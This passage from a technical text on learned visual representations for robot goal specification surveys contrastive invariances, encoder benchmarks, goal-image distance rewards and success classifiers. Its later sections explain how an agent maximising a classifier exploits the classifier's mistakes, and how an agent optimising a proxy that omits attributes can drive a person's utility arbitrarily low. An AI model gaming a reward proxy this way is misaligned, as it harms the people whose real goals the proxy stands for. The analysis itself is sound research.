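Suppose the alteration repaints the mug in one of its four colours, chosen independently at random for each copy. Suppose also that a share c of the code's squared length records colour, with perpendicular vectors for the four colours, and the rest records things the repainting doesn't change. The two copies have the same colour a quarter of the time, so their average similarity is 1 − c + c/4, which is 0.85 for c = 0.2 and 1 for c = 0. Colour doesn't help to pick out the partner either, because other photographs match the copy's colour just as often. The encoder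 does better if it uses that length for something else, so training tends to remove colour. The choice of alterations therefore determines which properties are treated as nuisances.

Methods such as BYOL and DINO train one network to predict another network's output for a different altered copy of the same photograph, without comparing either copy with other photographs. They include extra safeguards against producing the same code for every image. Because they still reward agreement between copies, they also push the encoder towards ignoring the alterations.

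Despite this pressure, the encoder may still give different outputs for altered versions of the same image. MoCo-v2, a widely used contrastive method, places a small extra network between the encoder and the loss during training, and users remove it afterwards. The encoder's own output can keep details that the extra network discards.

Xiao and colleagues warned in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* (2020) that invariance to colour helps with some tasks but hurts others, such as distinguishing species that differ mainly in colour. Their method, LooC, splits the representation into parts that stay sensitive to different changes in the image.

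### What the two copies do not share

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning*, worked out the loss with the tools of the information bottleneck. Call the two copies v₁ and v₂. Each serves as the target for the other, so a code z of v₁ is sufficient in their sense if it keeps everything v₁ reveals about v₂, and minimal if it keeps nothing else. For a later task with answer T, they prove that the minimal sufficient code satisfies

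I(v₁;T) = I(z;T) + I(v₁;T|v₂).

The last term is the information v₁ adds about the answer, T, once v₂ is known. The proof splits the information v₁ carries about T into a part that v₂ shares and a part that it doesn't. The minimal sufficient code keeps all of the shared part and none of the rest.

In the mug scene, let v₁ be the original image and v₂ a copy with the mug repainted at random. The original contains 2 bits about its mug's colour, and none of them can be recovered from the copy, so the minimal sufficient code contains 0 bits about colour. It still contains all the information about whether the mug is on the shelf. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the video and audio tracks of a recording share enough information to identify a person but not to track an object.

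Nobody knows during this training which unshared details a later task will need. Wang and colleagues add a term that rewards keeping information about the whole input, for instance by having a second network reconstruct the image from the code. They report that this improved three standard methods (SimCLR, BYOL and Barlow Twins) on classification, detection and segmentation. But the term rewards useful and useless details alike, so it moves the encoder towards storing everything and gives up invariance that other tasks may benefit from.

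The theorem also describes an ideal code. Wang and colleagues argue that contrastive training comes close to it because all the supervision comes from the other copy, but how close a real encoder comes has to be tested by experiment.

### Opposite tasks, opposite invariances

Ericsson and Gouk (2021), in *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?*, trained three encoders on ImageNet with MoCo-v2, changing only how the images were altered. They trained the spatial encoder on crops and flips, the appearance encoder on colour shifts, greyscale copies and blur, and the default encoder on all of these, as was standard practice. Xiao and colleagues had tested LooC only on recognition, so Ericsson and Gouk also included tasks that depend on position and pose.

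The table gives the cosine similarity between an image's codes before and after a change, and then the performance of linear readouts on two tasks. For facial landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes, the score is R², the share of the variation in position that the readout explains.

| | Default | Spatial | Appearance | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity after rotating the image | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
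| Similarity after shifting the hue | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy on kinds of flower | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| R² for facial landmarks | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.24 |

The appearance encoder did no better on flowers than a network with random weights, and neither did the spatial encoder on facial landmarks. Each had learned an invariance that helped with one task but removed information the other needed. The default encoder was a compromise that did best on flowers but lost a good deal on landmarks. For estimating body pose, the choice between the appearance and spatial encoders made no clear difference. They scored 0.25 and 0.24, a gap well within the variation between test runs.

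None of the encoders was trained on rotated images, so the spatial encoder's invariance to crops and flips had extended to rotation, a related change. It also carried over to real photographs, where two pictures of the same object from different angles had an average similarity of 0.88 for the spatial encoder and 0.64 for the appearance encoder. But the spatial encoder was also less sensitive than the appearance encoder to a moving spotlight, which a designer would hardly have predicted from its training on crops and flips.

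Ericsson and Gouk then concatenated the codes of all three encoders into one three times as long. This fused code scored 0.81 on flowers and 0.65 on landmarks, close to the best single encoder on each, and averaged 0.71 over six tasks, against 0.67 for the default encoder. Part of that gain comes from having more features, since three separately trained default encoders averaged 0.69 when concatenated. But they scored only 0.52 on landmarks, so the mix of invariances mattered on that task. The fused code transfers widely because it keeps whatever any of its parts keeps, much as the common refinement does.

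*No Free Lunch in Self Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) found that the choice of alterations affects the encoded features more in microscopy images than in everyday photographs, where the differences between classes are more obvious. An alteration that leaves a dog recognisable can remove the only visible difference between two groups of cells. The paper also reports that choosing alterations to suit the desired features improved performance.

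### What newer encoders train on

MoCo-v2 has since given way to other encoders. Robotics papers from 2026 mostly compare DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3, the image–text encoders SigLIP and SigLIP 2, and V-JEPA 2, which learns from video. Their training methods allow them to leave out different things:

| Training method | What the encoder learns to do | What it can leave out | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
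| Matching altered copies | give copies of one image similar codes | whatever the alterations change | MoCo-v2, DINO |
| Masked reconstruction | support filling in hidden patches, pixel by pixel | little in principle, small details in practice | MVP, VC-1 |
| Image–text training | match an image with its caption | whatever captions rarely mention | CLIP, SigLIP |
| Video prediction | predict the codes of hidden parts of a clip | whatever nobody could predict, and some of what they could | V-JEPA 2 |

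Masked reconstruction gives the encoder no reason to ignore colour, because the colours of the hidden pixels are part of the target. But, like an autoencoder, the encoder can lose details that cover few pixels. Image–text training gives the encoder little reason to record what captions leave out. For example, the caption "a mug on a table" doesn't mention the box that blocks the robot's way to the mug. DINOv2 is trained both to match altered copies of an image and to predict masked patches, so the alterations don't fully determine what it keeps.

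V-JEPA 2 predicts learned representations rather than pixels, so it can ignore details such as flickering leaves or carpet grain. It can also lose details that are easy to predict, because its targets come from a second encoder that learns alongside the main one. If both encoders leave out the same detail, the prediction error doesn't rise.

### Task state and distractors

Miao, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-VLA*, tested what information three of these encoders make available to a robot. They froze V-JEPA 2, DINOv2 and SigLIP and trained a small transformer on each to estimate facts about simulated manipulation scenes. From the codes of the two latest frames, the transformers estimated the current state of the arm and the relevant objects, and how that state would change over the next ten steps. V-JEPA 2 gave the lowest error on both. The transformers also estimated the lighting and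 background from the first frame of a recording. These don't affect the required actions, and V-JEPA 2 gave the highest error on them.

Miao and colleagues conclude that V-JEPA 2 keeps what the task needs and suppresses nuisances because its training favours whatever can be predicted. That explanation is incomplete, because lighting usually stays the same throughout a clip and so is among the easiest things to predict. In the previous section's analysis, an encoder that maximises information about its own next code has to keep such features. V-JEPA 2's objective allows it to drop lighting but doesn't require it to. The lighting test also used a single frame, which may put an encoder built for video at a disadvantage.

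The difference carried over to control. Miao and colleagues added each encoder's codes to a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. On long tasks, the model succeeded 25.8% of the time without extra codes, 33.6% with SigLIP and 41.0% with V-JEPA 2, while DINOv2 helped less than SigLIP. In scenes with changed backgrounds, V-JEPA 2 raised success from 10.1% to 23.9%. When the camera moved, success stayed below 1% with or without V-JEPA 2, so its codes did not make the model robust to a change of viewpoint.

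An encoder can also arrange the same information differently. Chapin, Machado and colleagues (2026), in *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features*, compared global codes (one vector for the whole image), dense codes (one vector for each small patch) and object-centric codes. An object-centric encoder has a fixed number of vectors, called slots, that compete for the patches until each slot covers roughly one object or region. The cleanest comparison is between DINOv2's 196 patch vectors and ten slots computed from them. These are success rates for policies trained on each, in scenes that differ from the training scenes:

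| Change to the scene | DINOv2 patches | Slots built on DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| New textures, simulation | 27% | 48% |
| New lighting, simulation | 52% | 71% |
| Extra objects, simulation | 39% | 21% |
| New textures or extra objects, real robot | 7% | 28% |

The slots are computed from the patch vectors of the current and earlier frames, so they can't contain information that those vectors lack. They helped because part of the separating was already done, which left the policy less to learn from a few demonstrations. The global encoders did worst in the changed simulated scenes (10% for VC-1 and 0% for R3M), but they also differ from the others in training data and method, so the format may not be the cause.

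Extra objects lowered success because ten slots were too few, so features of a new object got mixed into the slot for the gripper or the target. Chapin and colleagues call this slot merging, but it need not merge states in the sense used here, since the mixed slot may still differ between states. They also varied the number of slots in another version of the encoder, pretrained on robot videos. With extra objects, success was 34% with four slots and about 60% with 20. But in ordinary scenes, success fell from 76% with ten slots to roughly 61% with more, probably because the encoder split single objects into parts and the policy had more vectors to sort through. So even within one kind of simulated task, the best number of slots depended on how cluttered the scene was.

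### The last few millimetres

A robot that recognises a socket may still miss it by three millimetres. Deng, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-DIFT*, argue that encoders trained for recognition become insensitive to exactly these small offsets. They measured the cosine similarity between the codes of five points on the same object. The average was 0.78 for DINOv3 and 0.72 for SigLIP, but 0.48 for their own encoder, which they derived from an image-generating diffusion model and trained further on robot data. A low similarity is not a virtue in itself, since random codes would also have one, so the more telling evidence is how well policies perform:

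| Simulated task | SigLIP | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | DINO adapted to robot data | Robot-DIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening and closing drawers | 61% | 66% | 78% | 82% | 80% |
| Pressing buttons | 47% | 48% | 61% | 76% | 91% |
| Insertion | 6% | 8% | 17% | 20% | 46% |

The encoders perform similarly on drawers, where a rough grip is enough, but differ widely on insertion. Robot data alone doesn't explain the difference, because a DINO encoder adapted to such data stayed at 20% on insertion. Deng and colleagues found the same pattern on a real robot, where DINOv2 matched Robot-DIFT at sorting cups (55% each) but inserted a pin in only 5% of trials, compared with 35% for Robot-DIFT.

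Kim, Jayaraman and Posa (2026), in *On the Utility of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Policy Learning*, found that different encoders can work best even for two contact-rich tasks that both involve insertion. One task was to push a peg into a hole with a clearance of 3 to 15 millimetres, and the other was to push a book into a gap 3.5 millimetres too narrow, which means prying its neighbours apart. In simulation, a mask that marked the outline of the held object helped a lot with the book but not at all with the peg, which tends to be out of view at the critical moment. Theia, an encoder that combines several others, didn't beat a policy trained from scratch on either simulated task but clearly helped with real books. Kim and colleagues suspect that encoders trained on real photographs work less well on simulated images.

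These policies also received the raw colour and depth images, so adding features never removed information. Where a feature didn't help, it hadn't made anything easier to learn. Only exact data about contact and nearby surfaces, which the simulator supplied, improved results in all the simulated settings. Kim and colleagues conclude that choosing a representation for such work still requires a separate test for each task.

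Sharma, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control*, give similar evidence over a wider range of tasks. They trained policies for a two-handed robot on eight existing encoders and on their own encoder, CAIP, and compared the results over 12 trials per task. CAIP learns to match an image and instruction with the next two seconds of hand movement, mostly from 32,041 hours of first-person video.

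| Task | Best existing encoder | Its success | SigLIP 2 | CAIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold shorts | MVP | 54% | 4% | 69% |
| Pour | DINOv2 | 81% | 35% | 83% |
| Pick fruit | Qwen3.5's image encoder | 60% | 52% | 56% |
| Dispense soap | MVP and SigLIP 2 | 94% | 94% | 100% |
| Turn on a lamp | SigLIP 2 | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Pull out a tissue | R3M | 38% | 25% | 73% |

R3M had the lowest average of the eight existing encoders but was the best of them at pulling out a tissue. SigLIP 2 had the highest average, 43%, while choosing the best existing encoder for each task would have given an average of 63%. The 63% is an overestimate, because picking the best of eight after only 12 trials partly rewards luck. CAIP averaged 76%, so one encoder can do well on a whole family of tasks if its training suits them. But CAIP wasn't invariant to lighting, which was irrelevant to the tasks. Its average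 on three of them fell from 81% to 43% when the researchers dimmed the lights.

### A goal image as a reward

In all these robot experiments, a policy learned from demonstrations how to use the codes. Some systems use the codes more directly, to measure progress towards a goal that a person specifies with a picture:

1. Encode the goal image g to get φ(g).
2. Encode the current camera image s to get φ(s).
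3. Compute the goal distance, d = ‖φ(s) − φ(g)‖.
4. In reinforcement learning, give the agent the reward −d at each step. In planning, use a learned model to predict the code that each candidate sequence of actions would lead to, and choose the sequence whose predicted code is closest to φ(g).
5. Carry out the first action of that sequence, take a new image and plan again.

Assran and colleagues used this method on real robot arms in *V-JEPA 2* (2025). They froze the encoder and trained a model to predict how actions change its codes, using less than 62 hours of robot video. In two laboratories absent from that video, the arms picked up and placed a cup in 80% of trials and a box in 65%. For these tasks, people also supplied images of intermediate stages, such as the object in the gripper, so distance to the final image didn't have to guide the whole movement.

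Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, planned with frozen DINOv2 codes in simulation. When they compared images patch by patch, the planner pushed a T-shaped block into the right position and angle in about 90% of trials. When they used DINOv2's single summary vector for the whole image, it succeeded in fewer than half. Both versions used the same network weights, so the format of the code alone can determine whether distance to the goal is useful for planning.

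Goal distance weights each feature by how far it happens to shift the encoder's code. Suppose the goal image shows folded shorts with the robot's hands out of the picture. Suppose also that hands in view shift the code by 3 units, and that a missing second fold shifts it by 0.5 units in a perpendicular direction. With the shorts half folded and the hands in view, the goal distance is √(3² + 0.5²), or about 3.04. Making the second fold with the hands still in view reduces it to 3.00, while pulling the hands away without making the fold reduces it to 0.50. If the reward is the reduction in distance, pulling the hands away is rewarded about 60 times as much as making the fold, even though the code records the fold perfectly.

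Sharma and colleagues saw failures of roughly this kind. When folding shorts, the robot sometimes never attempted the second fold. When pouring, it often grasped the cups correctly but tipped one before they were lined up. They suggest that half-folded shorts have features much like those of finished ones, and that two red cups close together look nearly the same whether or not they are aligned. They saw the same failures with other encoders. But these were trained policies, which didn't use goal distance, and they did not measure how similar the codes were. A policy that had learned too little from its 200 or so demonstrations could fail in the same way even with a good encoder. Such similarity would affect a planner that relies on goal distance more, because it has no demonstrations to show that the second fold matters. Even an encoder with ideal weights would not determine which features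 of the goal image the person cares about.

### Absent, or present but faint

If the encoder gives half-folded and fully folded shorts exactly the same code, only a different encoder or another camera view will help. If the codes differ slightly, a trained readout may be enough to tell them apart. Checking for each case requires a different test.

Success on new images shows that the information is present. The information in a code Z about an answer T is at least

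H(T) − (the readout's average logarithmic loss),

with the loss in bits. For a balanced yes-or-no question, a readout with an average loss of 0.2 bits on new images proves that the code carries at least 0.8 bits. Failure proves much less, because a larger readout or more labels might succeed. To show that information is absent, a tester has to find images with different answers and identical codes, as Jacobsen and colleagues did for the class scores of their invertible network. Cosine similarity and goal distance measure only how strongly a difference shows up in the code.

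By this standard, the colour invariance that Ericsson and Gouk measured was far from complete. Their appearance encoder's codes for images before and after a hue shift had a similarity of 0.99. Yet on rendered scenes, a flexible readout could still recover the background's colour from the codes with an R² of 0.88 and the object's colour with 0.56, though the spotlight's colour with only 0.22. Ericsson and Gouk also found that the spatial encoder kept an object's position, with an R² between 0.84 and 0.91, although its training on crops favoured invariance to position. Miao and colleagues suggest that crops also make DINO-style encoders less sensitive to position. If so, those encoders probably still represent position, but weakly.

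V-JEPA 2's low error on the state of the arm and objects is good evidence that its codes contain that state. Its high error on lighting shows only that one small transformer, given one frame, couldn't extract the lighting from those codes as well as it could from the other encoders' codes.

Deng and colleagues trained policies on an unmodified DINOv2 and varied the readout. On a set of simulated tasks, the robot succeeded in 58% of trials with the network's usual output and 83% with a readout that combined four of its layers. Much of the missing detail was therefore available somewhere inside DINOv2. The usual output may still have lacked it, because the later layers could have merged states that the earlier ones kept apart. A planner that compares only the final codes can't use details that survive only in earlier layers.

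A similar test could settle the case of the shorts. Researchers would photograph many pairs of shorts half folded and fully folded, freeze the encoder, train a classifier on its output for some of the pairs and test it on the rest. High accuracy would show that the encoder keeps the difference and suggest that the fault lies in the policy. To rely on distance to the goal image as well, researchers would have to check that half-folded shorts lie farther from that image than finished shorts do, even when the lighting, the position of the hands or the shorts themselves have changed. Rescaling the code can sometimes correct the order of these distances, as a single linear layer did for CLIP's captions, but the right scaling depends on the task, and a fixed encoder that takes no prompt applies the same scaling to every goal.

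## Specifying a goal by example alone

In this section, a task is a goal, meaning a set of states that count as success. A person specifies the goal by giving the agent one or more goal examples, with no instruction, reward function or demonstration.

An encoder that gives every state a different code can serve any task, provided that each task has its own readout. A planner that scores states by the distance between their codes and the goal's code has no task-specific readout. It uses the same distance function for every goal, so that function determines which differences from the goal image matter.

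### One photograph, two goals

Suppose the goal image shows an upright red mug on the shelf and a harbour picture on the wall. One person takes this image because they want a mug of any colour on the shelf, and another because they want a red mug anywhere. The table compares two other states, both with an upright mug.

| State | Differs from the goal image in | Success if the goal is a mug on the shelf | Success if the goal is a red mug |
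|---|---|---|---|
| Red mug on the table, harbour on the wall | location | no | yes |
| Blue mug on the shelf, portrait on the wall | colour, picture | yes | no |

Suppose the code records all four features of the scene, and the squared goal distance is the sum of the weights of the features that differ. If every weight is 1, the red mug on the table is at distance 1 and the blue mug on the shelf at √2, or about 1.41. The robot therefore prefers the red mug on the table, which is wrong for the person who cares about location. Correcting this requires

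w(location) > w(colour) + w(picture),

but the person who cares about colour needs the opposite inequality. Setting the picture's weight to zero makes sense for both people, but it doesn't remove the conflict between location and colour.

No fixed distance can work for both goals, because it must either put these two states in one order or tie them, and the goals need opposite orders. A separate readout for each goal handles this case, because one can check the location in the code and the other can check the colour.

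When each task has its own readout h, the reward is h(φ(s)). Goal distance instead uses the reward −‖φ(s) − φ(g)‖ for every task, and only the goal image g can change. Two people who choose the same photograph for different reasons therefore give the agent the same reward. In the mug scene, goal distance can express at most 256 different rewards, one for each goal image, but any of the 2²⁵⁶ yes-or-no questions counted earlier could define success.

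The ambiguity does no harm if the robot can reproduce the photograph exactly, since that satisfies both people. It matters when an exact match is impossible, for instance if the only mug in the house is blue, or when it requires work nobody wanted, such as changing the picture on the wall. A person can reduce the problem by photographing the room as it is now, with only the mug moved. Everything else then already matches, so the robot can reduce the distance only by moving the mug. But the person has to put the mug in place first, and a change in the light or an arm in view can still shift the code more than the mug does.

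### Sixteen goals behind one image

Suppose a goal requires some subset of the four features to match the photograph. There are 2⁴ = 16 such goals, from "all four must match" to "anything counts as success", and the photograph fits all of them.

A state that differs from the image in k features satisfies 2⁴⁻ᵏ of these goals. The red mug on the table satisfies eight and the blue mug on the shelf satisfies four, so if all 16 goals are equally likely, the robot should prefer the red mug on the table. Weighting the goals equally is sensible for a robot that knows nothing about the person, but it leads to the wrong choice for a person who cares about location.

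We can make this exact for other weights. Suppose each feature i matters with probability qᵢ, independently of the rest. A state is a success if none of the features in which it differs matters, so its probability of success is the product of (1 − qᵢ) over those features. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into the sum

Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = −log₂(1 − qᵢ),

which is a squared goal distance of the kind used above. Each set of weights thus corresponds to a guess about how likely each feature is to matter. Weights of 1 correspond to even odds for every feature. If people care about location 90% of the time, colour 30% and the picture 1%, the weights are about 3.3, 0.5 and 0.01, and the blue mug on the shelf becomes the closer match. A pretrained encoder also weights features, but its weights come from photographs and training objectives that have nothing to do with this person's goals.

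If a second example of success differs from the first only in showing a blue mug, colour can't be a requirement, which rules out eight of the 16 goals. A second example that differs in colour, orientation and picture rules out 14, leaving only "the mug is on the shelf" and "anything counts". Ruling out the same 14 goals usually takes more examples if they are picked at random from the 64 states with the mug on the shelf. Two random examples differ in all three irrelevant features only 33% of the time. With five, there is a 93% chance that each irrelevant feature varies at least once.

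This progress depends on assuming that a goal is a list of features to match. "The mug is anywhere but the floor" is not one of the 16. If every set of states were equally likely to be the goal, the no-free-lunch argument would apply, and the examples would give no information about the states the person hadn't shown.

### What further successes can and cannot show

Examples of success never rule out the goal "every state counts as success", because every example is consistent with it. To favour a narrower goal, the agent needs an assumption about how the person chose the examples. The size principle, a standard part of Bayesian models of how people generalise, assumes that the person picks them at random from all the successful states. If the goal has G successful states, any particular sequence of n examples then has probability 1/Gⁿ, so smaller goals that fit the examples become more likely.

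Suppose three examples all show a red mug on the shelf, but vary in orientation and picture.

| Goal | Successful states | Odds against it, compared with "red and on the shelf" |
|---|---|---|
| The mug is red and on the shelf | 16 | – |
| The mug is on the shelf | 64 | 64 to 1 |
| Anything counts | 256 | 4,096 to 1 |

The odds of 64 to 1 come from (64/16)³ and assume the agent considered the goals equally likely beforehand. Three red mugs in a row would be unlikely if any colour were acceptable.

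But the person may own only one mug. The examples are then red because no other mug was available, and their colour is no evidence about the goal. The size principle relies on an assumption that psychologists call strong sampling. Under the alternative, weak sampling, the examples arise independently of the goal and happen to be successes. Every goal that fits the examples then gives them the same probability, so three examples with a red mug don't change the odds between those goals.

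An agent that wrongly assumes strong sampling can become very confident in a mistake. If all three photographs come from one room with one red mug and the harbour on the wall, the size principle favours "red, on the shelf and beside the harbour" over "on the shelf" by 32³, or 32,768 to 1. More photographs of the same room increase its confidence in the mistake.

Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people followed the size principle more often when the experiment made strong sampling explicit than when sampling was weak or unspecified, but they didn't follow it consistently. The experiment tested how people interpret examples, not how they choose them, so a designer can't learn from it which assumption an agent should make about its user.

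A related ambiguity arises when a state leads to success only some of the time. Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, study agents that receive a set of success examples and try to maximise the chance of future success. By Bayes' rule, the probability that state s solves the task is

P(success | s) = P(s | success) · P(success) / P(s),

where P(s) is how often the user was in state s. The examples reveal only P(s | success). Suppose the goal is a mug that is still unbroken in the evening, and the user has 100 photographs of successes, 80 with the mug on the shelf and 20 with it on the windowsill. If the user tried the shelf 160 times and the windowsill 20 times, the shelf works half the time and the windowsill always works. If the user tried the shelf 80 times and the windowsill 40 times, it is the other way round. The photographs are the same in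 both cases.

By default, Eysenbach and colleagues assume that the user visits each state as often as the agent does in its own data. They point out that this can fail when the user and agent have different abilities. For example, a person tidying up may put most things on a shelf at eye level, while a robot's data come mostly from shelves near the ground. The robot would then rate higher shelves as more satisfactory, although they may be much harder for it to reach.

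Their alternative is to plan for the worst possible P(s). They prove that this amounts to matching the distribution of states the agent visits to the distribution of the examples, as measured by the squared Hellinger distance. An agent following this rule tries to reach many of the examples, including the difficult ones, so it still succeeds some of the time if a few are mislabelled. But the rule doesn't determine which features matter. If every example shows a red mug beside a picture of a harbour, matching the examples means reproducing the mug's colour and the picture too, as far as the agent can.

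In their experiments, variety in the examples did help. They train a classifier to predict future success directly, without first learning a reward. If Q(s, a) is the discounted probability of future success, it satisfies

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) P(success | s) + γ E[Q(s′, a′)],

the same kind of equation as for action values, with the chance of success in place of the reward. The classifier learns to give the examples a high score, and it uses its own prediction for the next state as the target for everything else. In one simulated task, a robot arm had to reach a red object whose size changed from one attempt to the next. The arm couldn't change the object's size, so it could never reproduce any of the examples, yet it learned to reach the object. With a single goal image, Eysenbach and colleagues note, their problem reduces to reaching that particular state. Their method and its rivals all struggled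 with harder tasks that used images, and they suggest that better representations may be needed there.

### Classifiers and failures

A single failure rules out the goal "anything counts". The most informative failure differs from a success in only one feature. If the person labels an image of the red mug on the table, with the harbour still on the wall, as a failure, then location must be required. That failure and the two successes that share only their location make three labelled images, which are enough to identify one goal out of the 16.

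A success classifier is a readout trained on such labels. It estimates the probability of success from an image, and the agent receives the logarithm of that probability as its reward. Unlike goal distance, a classifier can be trained separately for each task, so it can learn which differences to ignore.

*End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) uses a bookshelf task to show the difference between a success classifier and a single goal image. The robot had to put a book into any empty slot, and the examples showed books in more than one slot. With the classifier, the robot usually chose the nearest slot, whereas a single goal image would have sent it to the same slot wherever it started.

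But an agent that maximises a classifier's output also searches for the classifier's mistakes, and may get a high score for reaching images unlike any in the training data. Singh and colleagues write that preventing this completely would require failure examples covering the whole range of possible states, which nobody can collect by hand. VICE, a method Fu and colleagues introduced in 2018, keeps retraining the classifier with every state the agent visits labelled as a failure. *SERL* (2024), a software suite for robot learning, includes VICE alongside ordinary classifiers.

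VICE removes the need to collect failures, but it also labels real successes as failures. Suppose the training set contains equal numbers of examples and visited states, and let f(s) and v(s) be the shares of state s in each. The best classifier then gives s a success probability of

f(s) / (f(s) + v(s)).

If the agent reproduces the examples perfectly, the classifier's score is 1/2 everywhere, which is harmless because no state scores higher than another. But if all the examples show a red mug and the robot puts a blue one on the shelf, the examples give that state zero probability, and the classifier learns to reject a state the person may have been happy with. A neural network generalises between similar images, so it may not reject the blue mug completely, but training pushes it towards doing so.

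Singh and colleagues therefore let the robot ask. At intervals, it showed a person the image it had rated most likely to be a success since the last question, and the person answered yes or no. This concentrates the person's effort on false successes, which are the errors an agent can exploit. They compared four classifiers on a real robot arm, starting each task with 80 examples of success and running ten trials with each trained policy:

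| Task | Classifier trained once | VICE | Questions only | VICE and questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book in an empty slot | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

The combined method needed 25 to 75 answers per task and one to four hours of practice. These are only three tasks, but it is striking that Singh and colleagues' classifier failed when they trained it only once. It had 80 examples of success, far more than the one photograph in the mug example, but they lacked information about near misses.

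If a frozen encoder gives red and blue mugs the same code, no classifier trained on those codes can express the eight of the 16 goals that require colour, however many photographs the person takes. Examples of success alone would never reveal the problem. If the person also provided failures, they might label a red mug as a success and an otherwise identical blue mug as a failure. The classifier could not fit opposite labels to the same code, and this would warn the person of the problem. Singh and colleagues avoided this limit by training their classifiers directly on the pixels.

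### What an omitted feature can cost

An agent whose reward depends only on the code has no preference between states that share the same code. If the encoder ignores whether the mug is upright, a robot carrying a full mug to the shelf loses no reward by spilling the coffee. It has a reason to spill it only if tipping the mug is quicker or easier.

Singh and colleagues saw a mild version of this in the cloth task. For comparison, they gave a robot only the position of its gripper and a reward for bringing the gripper close to a target position. That representation is the same whether the cloth lies smoothly over the box or has missed it. The gripper moved in a straight line to the right place, but the cloth did not end up on the box.

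Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that omissions can be arbitrarily harmful under certain conditions. In their model, the state of the world consists of several attributes that a person values, and the agent pursues an objective that depends on only some of them. The conditions are:

- The person's utility is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- The attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point one can rise only if another falls.
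- The agent's objective is continuous, rises with every attribute it includes, and omits at least one.
- The agent pushes its objective as high as it can go.
- For every level of utility, the possible states with at least that much utility form a compact set. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or bad.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Under these conditions, for any level of utility, the agent eventually drives the person's utility to or below that level. What counts as "far enough" depends on the level. The core of the proof is that as long as an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the agent can improve its score by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise an attribute that counts.

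In a small example that meets the conditions, a robot works with speed x and care y, where x + y ≤ 0. The person's utility is −(e⁻ˣ + e⁻ʸ), but the robot's objective is only speed.

| Speed | Care | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −3.1 |
| 0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| 1 | −1 | −3.1 |
| 3 | −3 | −20.1 |
| 5 | −5 | −148.4 |

The robot starts slow and careful. Speeding up helps at first, but speeding up further cancels the gain and then does severe damage. If something prevents care from falling below −0.5, the robot stops at a utility of −2.3, which is still better than where it started. This is why the theorem needs the last condition.

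The theorem doesn't apply directly to goal distance. Its agent always gains from more of the attributes that count, whereas an agent minimising goal distance has nothing further to gain once the codes match and the distance is zero. The danger arises mainly before then, because an agent that receives the reward −d at every step gets more reward by reaching the goal sooner, and may sacrifice anything the code omits to do so. The theorem also assumes a kind of competition for resources that doesn't hold between the features of the mug scene, so it shows what can go wrong under such competition but doesn't show that every omission leads to disaster. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) connects this kind of result with research on Goodhart's law, which studies how optimising a proxy for a goal can lead away from the goal.

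Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the loss disappears if the agent holds every omitted attribute at its starting value, because gains on its objective are then real gains for the person. They say this is hard to do when the set of attributes is large and unknown. Holding attributes fixed also conflicts with invariance, since an agent can't keep a mug upright if its representation doesn't register whether the mug is upright. A goal readout may safely ignore orientation, but a check for side effects needs it, which is a reason to keep distinctions the goal doesn't require. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy is for people to revise the objective as the agent works.

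### Do better goal representations help?

If goal distance causes these problems, a better representation of the goal might improve results. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, using simulated robots that learn from recorded data to reach chosen places in a maze. They used the dual representation described earlier, in which a goal's code lists its distances from other states. A computer can calculate these distances exactly in a maze, so the team could compare a learned code with an ideal one.

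In six of nine comparisons, they found no clear difference. The exact code did better in two and the learned code in one. They then replaced the distances with random numbers, using a fixed list for each cell of the maze. These are the success rates in a large maze with a four-legged robot, using a learning algorithm called GCIVL:

| Goal code | Success |
|---|---|
| Learned distances | 32.2% |
| Exact distances | 30.0% |
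| Random numbers | 31.9% |

Attaching the same kind of random code to the robot's current position instead of its goal raised success by 39.6 percentage points. Adding sines and cosines of the robot's coordinates, which requires no map, raised the score with the learned goal code from 32.2% to 83.9%. With these position features, the goal code's learned distances still added 12.9 points over the plain goal coordinates. The error ranges are also wide enough that the experiments could have missed small effects of goal quality.

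This result fits the readout argument better than it first appears to, because the robot's policy is a trained readout. It learns what to do for each goal code from data in which success means reaching the goal. It only needs the codes to distinguish one goal from another, and random numbers do that. A planner that used distances between the random codes as its reward would get no useful guidance, because any two cells would be about 22.6 units apart, whether they were neighbours or at opposite ends of the maze. There is also no ambiguity in the mazes about what the person wants, since the goal is always to reach a certain place. Sakib and colleagues worked with coordinates rather than camera images, and the benefits of their position features did not carry over to manipulation tasks.

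*Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Shahriar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead changes what the goal input contains. At every step, a detector finds the target object in the robot's camera image and marks it with a box. The robot receives this box as an extra image layer, called a mask. The mask shows where the target is but leaves out its colour, its shape and everything around it, so the designers have in effect already chosen which feature of the goal matters.

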